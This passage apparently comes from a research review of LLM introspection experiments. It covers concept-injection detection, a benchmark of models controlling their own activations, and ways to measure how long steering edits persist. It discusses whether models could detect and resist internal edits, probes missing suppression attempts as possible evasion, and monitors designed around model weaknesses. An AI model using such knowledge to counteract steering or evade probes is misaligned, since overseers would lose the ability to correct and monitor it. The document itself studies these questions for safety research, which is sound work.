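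A correct answer has several possible explanations. The vector for "bread" may directly make the model more likely to say "bread", so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model has identified anything about its own state. A strong injection may also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection, and argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

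The model might also detect that something is unusual without detecting that someone has changed its hidden states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their hidden states from manipulation of the input. They argue that success on the test reflects general anomaly detection. This is a strong objection to calling the ability introspection, but it matters less for steering, because general anomaly detection could still lead a model to resist an edit, although odd prompts would also trigger it.

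Other results suggest that the standard question underestimates what models can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates with no false positives, and the effect is strongest when the model plays its trained assistant persona. Removing refusal directions raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%, so training to refuse may hide some of the ability. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes an open model that nearly always answers "no", although the injection slightly raises the logit of "yes". Explaining how introspection might work makes this shift much larger. Incorrect explanations and poetic ones about resonance and echoes also do this, so it is harder to say what the prompt changes.

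Training can make detection reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which initially detected only 1.2% of injections, to report a concept added at a single token. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and name the concept with 84% accuracy. The training barely improved the model's ability to control concepts in its own activations, so a model that detects an edit can't necessarily counteract it.

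In December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this work in *LLM Introspection*, reran existing experiments on a wide range of models, and tested how much rival explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results fairly messy and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. These factors include a model's tendency to deny having mental states, which can make its reports inaccurate. The strongest candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders can't test in this way, so Shiller thinks it is up to the companies to show that their models are different. On this evidence, models do detect injected concepts in some settings, but there is little reason to think that this currently protects them from steering.

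### Changing activations on request

To resist an edit internally, a model would also need some control over its hidden states. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a benchmark from August 2026, measures this control in 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model has to copy a sentence exactly while following an instruction, such as to think about bread. The benchmark measures how far the model's hidden states move along a direction for bread, which is computed from the prompt "Tell me about bread" and a baseline of 99 unrelated words.

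| Measure | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Think about the concept | Nearly all models raise it, often by a lot |
| Suppress | Not think about it | Near zero, since the concept only returns to its usual level |
| Dial rank | Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Most models get the order right |
| Temporal control | Think about it in one part of the sentence only | Varies widely |
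| Coverage | Keep it active on every type of word | Varies widely |
| Layer targeting | Think about it at one named layer only | Near zero in every model |

The overall score ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, came first. In OLMo models, the score rose during pretraining and then levelled off.

The zeros for layer targeting show a clear difference between a model and an experimenter, who can edit any layer directly. The residual stream may partly explain these zeros, since it carries a concept written at one layer to later layers. Models also have no obvious reason to learn which layer is which. The researchers suggest building monitors that exploit such weaknesses, for example by reading particular layers.

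They also report that probes caught nearly every attempt to think about a concept but missed most cases where the model was told not to think about it. These misses are weak evidence of evasion, because if "don't think about bread" leaves the concept at its usual level, a probe set to ignore that level should find nothing. A commenter also objected that the model may store "avoid bread" or "bread at intensity 4" as a description of its task, in a different direction from bread itself. If so, the benchmark shows that instructions change hidden states in an orderly way, but not that a model can adjust a chosen state as an experimenter does.

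### Measuring how long an edit lasts

Most steerability scores record the effect on a single answer token. To measure persistence, an experimenter could run the model with and without the edit and compare the logit difference for the target behaviour at each later token. If eₜ is the change in logit difference t tokens after the first measurement, persistence is eₜ/e₀, the share of the initial effect that remains. Suppose two edits each raise the logit difference by 2 at first, so their plasticity would be equal by a single-token score. After 20 tokens, one still raises it by 1.5 and the other by 0.1, so their persistence is 0.75 and 0.05.

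The result depends on whether the experimenter changes the hidden state once or continuously. After a single change, later tokens can still pick up the edit by attending to the edited position, though in Elie's experiments most of the immediate effect was gone by the next token. Under constant steering, a fall in eₜ means that something is counteracting the vector, as in the replies that recovered from off-topic steering. Scoring only the first sentence would have led the experimenter to count those replies as successful steering.

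The effect of an edit can also last through the text that the model wrote while steered, even after the steering stops. The experimenter can distinguish this from persistence in the hidden states by measuring the effect twice, once while the model writes freely and once while the steered and unsteered runs receive the same fixed text. If the effect lasts only when the model writes freely, it comes from the text, and the hidden states have returned to roughly what they would have been without the edit.
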